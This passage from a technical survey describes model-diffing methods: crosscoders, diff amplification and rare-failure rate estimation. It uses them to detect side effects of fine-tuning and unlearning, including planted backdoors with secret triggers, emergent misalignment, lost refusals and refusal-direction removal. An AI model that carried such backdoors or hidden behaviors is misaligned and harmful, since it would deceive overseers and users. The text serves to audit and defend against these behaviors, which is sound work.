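Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare what happens inside the two models. Their method, MNEME, runs both models on the same 200 million tokens of generic text or chat and records their activations, $a$ and $a'$, at one layer. It then trains a small network called a crosscoder to rebuild both from one shared list of features:

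$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\Psi([a; a'])\big), \qquad a \approx zD, \qquad a' \approx zD'$$

The encoder $\Psi$ turns the activations into feature strengths, and TopK keeps only the strongest. Each row of $D$ is a feature's contribution to the original model's activations, and the same row of $D'$ is its contribution to the changed model's. If the row has a much smaller norm in $D'$, the intervention has suppressed the feature. A language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it most, and another step assigns the feature to a subject such as chemistry or law. Kassem and colleagues then check whether the affected subjects match those in which benchmark scores fell.

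The paper's introduction reports accuracy of up to 95% for unlearning hazardous knowledge, 85% for harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety, and 50% for emergent misalignment. The detailed results instead give 93% for harmless fine-tuning and 68% for emergent misalignment. For unlearning, the text of the results gives 92% to 98%, but the chart shows 88% for the model that the text puts at 98%.

The definition of accuracy is a bigger problem:

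$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\text{degraded subjects} \cap \text{predicted subjects}|}{|\text{degraded subjects}|}$$

False alarms don't lower this score, so a method that flagged every subject would get 100%. Choosing subjects at random scored 47% on the unlearning task. In a fairer baseline, GPT-4o guessed the affected subjects from the nature of the training. Its guesses scored only 41% to 47% after unlearning, which suggests that MNEME adds information there. On harmless fine-tuning, they scored 94%, slightly more than MNEME.

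MNEME still depends on the choice of reference distribution, because its crosscoder learns features from generic text. A subject that supplies one token in 10,000 contributes about 20,000 of the 200 million tokens. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that rare abilities may need extra text. They also describe their results as correlational, so a suppressed chemistry feature is a reason to test chemistry questions, not proof that the answers got worse.

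### Amplifying the difference

Some changes are hard to find because the changed model shows them in only a tiny share of its replies. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) makes them more common by exaggerating the difference between the models. Let $\ell$ and $\ell'$ be the scores that the original and changed models give each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The amplified score is

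$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell' + \alpha(\ell' - \ell), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{\text{amp}}(v) \propto p'(v)\left(\frac{p'(v)}{p(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tester samples one token from $p_{\text{amp}}$, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. Suppose an intervention raises the probability that a reply begins with a dangerous token from 0.0001 to 0.001. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified probability is about 0.01, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is about 0.09. A few dozen samples would then probably reveal a change that would take thousands to find without amplification.

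Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, one reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification raised this to one in 30. Another model had a backdoor that made it repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a secret trigger. On random prompts, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from one reply in 5,000 to one in 50.

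In a third experiment, amplification revealed a change before it appeared in ordinary samples. A small OLMo model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples, both before a round of training and 5% of the way through it. With amplification, the partly trained model complied once in 25 samples. The fully trained model complied once in 100 samples without amplification.

Other groups have also used the idea. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the same kind of difference to look for hidden behavior in fine-tuned models, and *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on the technique in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodfire's experiments all involve fine-tuning, but the formula requires only the two models' next-token scores, so a tester could also apply it to an edit or a steering vector.

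Amplification helps mainly with rare replies and less with rare prompts. Goodfire could find the backdoor without the trigger because the hostile phrase had leaked slightly into ordinary replies. If an intervention changed the model only on harmful requests, we would still need harmful requests to detect it. The amplification strength $\alpha$ also has to be chosen carefully, because too large a value makes the text incoherent, and the suitable value ranged from 0.3 to 20 across the three experiments.

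### From a found failure to a rate

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it. Goodfire notes that amplification, for example, would overestimate how often a rare behavior occurs, because it is designed to make that behavior more common.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* separates two questions that a single score can confuse. A language model reads pairs of replies to new prompts and decides whether a described difference appears and, if so, whether it points to the right model:

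$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where it appears}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it points to the right model}}{\text{pairs where it appears}}$$

The paper applied this to a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives more harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 prompts. A tester who ranked differences by frequency might have overlooked this difference.

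To estimate how often a failure found by the search occurs, the tester can describe the kind of prompt that caused it and collect new prompts of that kind without looking at either model's answers. Suppose the search finds several questions about children's doses on which the edited medical assistant wrongly gives 60 mg. The tester collects 200 new questions about children's doses and finds that the edit has made 30 answers wrong, a rate of 15%. If such questions make up 0.2% of real use, the edit causes new errors on them in 0.03% of all replies. The tester must exclude the original questions from the calculation because the search selected them for failing.

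The new stratum can also correct a forecast made with the method of Jones and colleagues. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, these forecasts are usually too high, but they can be too low if a stratum with many failures is missing.

A different calculation is needed when the prompt is known and only the bad reply is rare. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the token scores of Qwen3-4B with those of a copy whose refusal direction had been removed. They measured the compliance rate in mixtures where compliance was common, then extrapolated its logarithm to the unmodified model. They tested this on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method identified the requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries about as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies.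 *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also samples from less safe versions of a model, but reweights the failures by how likely they are under the model being tested. It can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Both approaches can go wrong if the less safe model fails in a different way. A comment on the post by Pernice and Aranguri gives the example of a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe version uses only "numbskull", the extrapolation will put the rate of insults at about one in a million, an eleventh of the true rate.

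Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem in their coding tests. For one target, none of the programs that failed in direct sampling appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. For another target, the amplified failures included only 12% of the direct ones, and extrapolation gave an estimate about eight times too low. A tester can't measure the overlap between amplified and direct failures without the direct sampling that the method is meant to avoid.

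### When a search finds nothing

An empty result can mean that the intervention had no side effects, that the search started in the wrong place, or that the judge didn't count the side effect as a failure. The knowledge-hole search illustrates the last two possibilities. The questions it found for RMU stayed close to virology and vaccines, while those for the other methods extended to food, folklore and entertainment. Ko and colleagues think the difference reflects what RMU damages, but the RMU search also started from different seed questions.

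Their reward also favors obvious breakdowns. A question that draws a fluent reply with the wrong dose can score at most 9, so they would not have kept it. To check the judge, they had three different models score one set of results, and each gave the lowest score to between 58% and 61% of the searched prompts. This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the judges would notice a subtle error. A search for lost refusals would need a different reward, such as the harmfulness of the changed model's reply minus that of the original model's reply.

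Searches can also miss changes that researchers know are there. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Two search methods compared its replies with the original model's on 1,000 real user prompts, and neither found the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it, and later analysis showed that the trained model never stated it outright in these replies.

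An agent that wrote its own prompts also missed the assumption about gender. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), a language model questions both models for up to ten rounds, forms a hypothesis and tries to confirm it. Fifty runs with different starting prompts found several other real differences in the same Gemma model, including shorter replies and fewer reminders that it was an AI. Google DeepMind suggests that these were more noticeable than the gender assumption. A conspicuous change in style could likewise keep the agent from finding a dangerous one, so a tester should tell the agent to set aside differences it has already found and keep looking.

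The agent did better on models with planted behavior, such as replying in French whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. It was generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger, so a tester can learn that a model sometimes gives dangerous answers without learning which prompts to sample to measure the rate. As a check for false alarms, the agent was also given two identical models, and it rarely reported differences between them.

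Planted changes are also the best way to judge an empty result. Let $\pi_0$ be the tester's initial probability that a side effect exists, and $h$ the probability that the search would find it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability is

$$\frac{\pi_0(1-h)}{\pi_0(1-h) + (1-\pi_0)}$$

If $\pi_0$ is 20%, the probability falls only to about 15% when the search finds 30% of such changes, but to about 1% when it finds 95%. The planted changes must be as hard to find as the side effect that worries the tester. Pope and colleagues recovered all 36 personalities that they had planted through instructions, but those instructions changed replies in nearly every group of prompts. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a change confined to one harmful request in a hundred.
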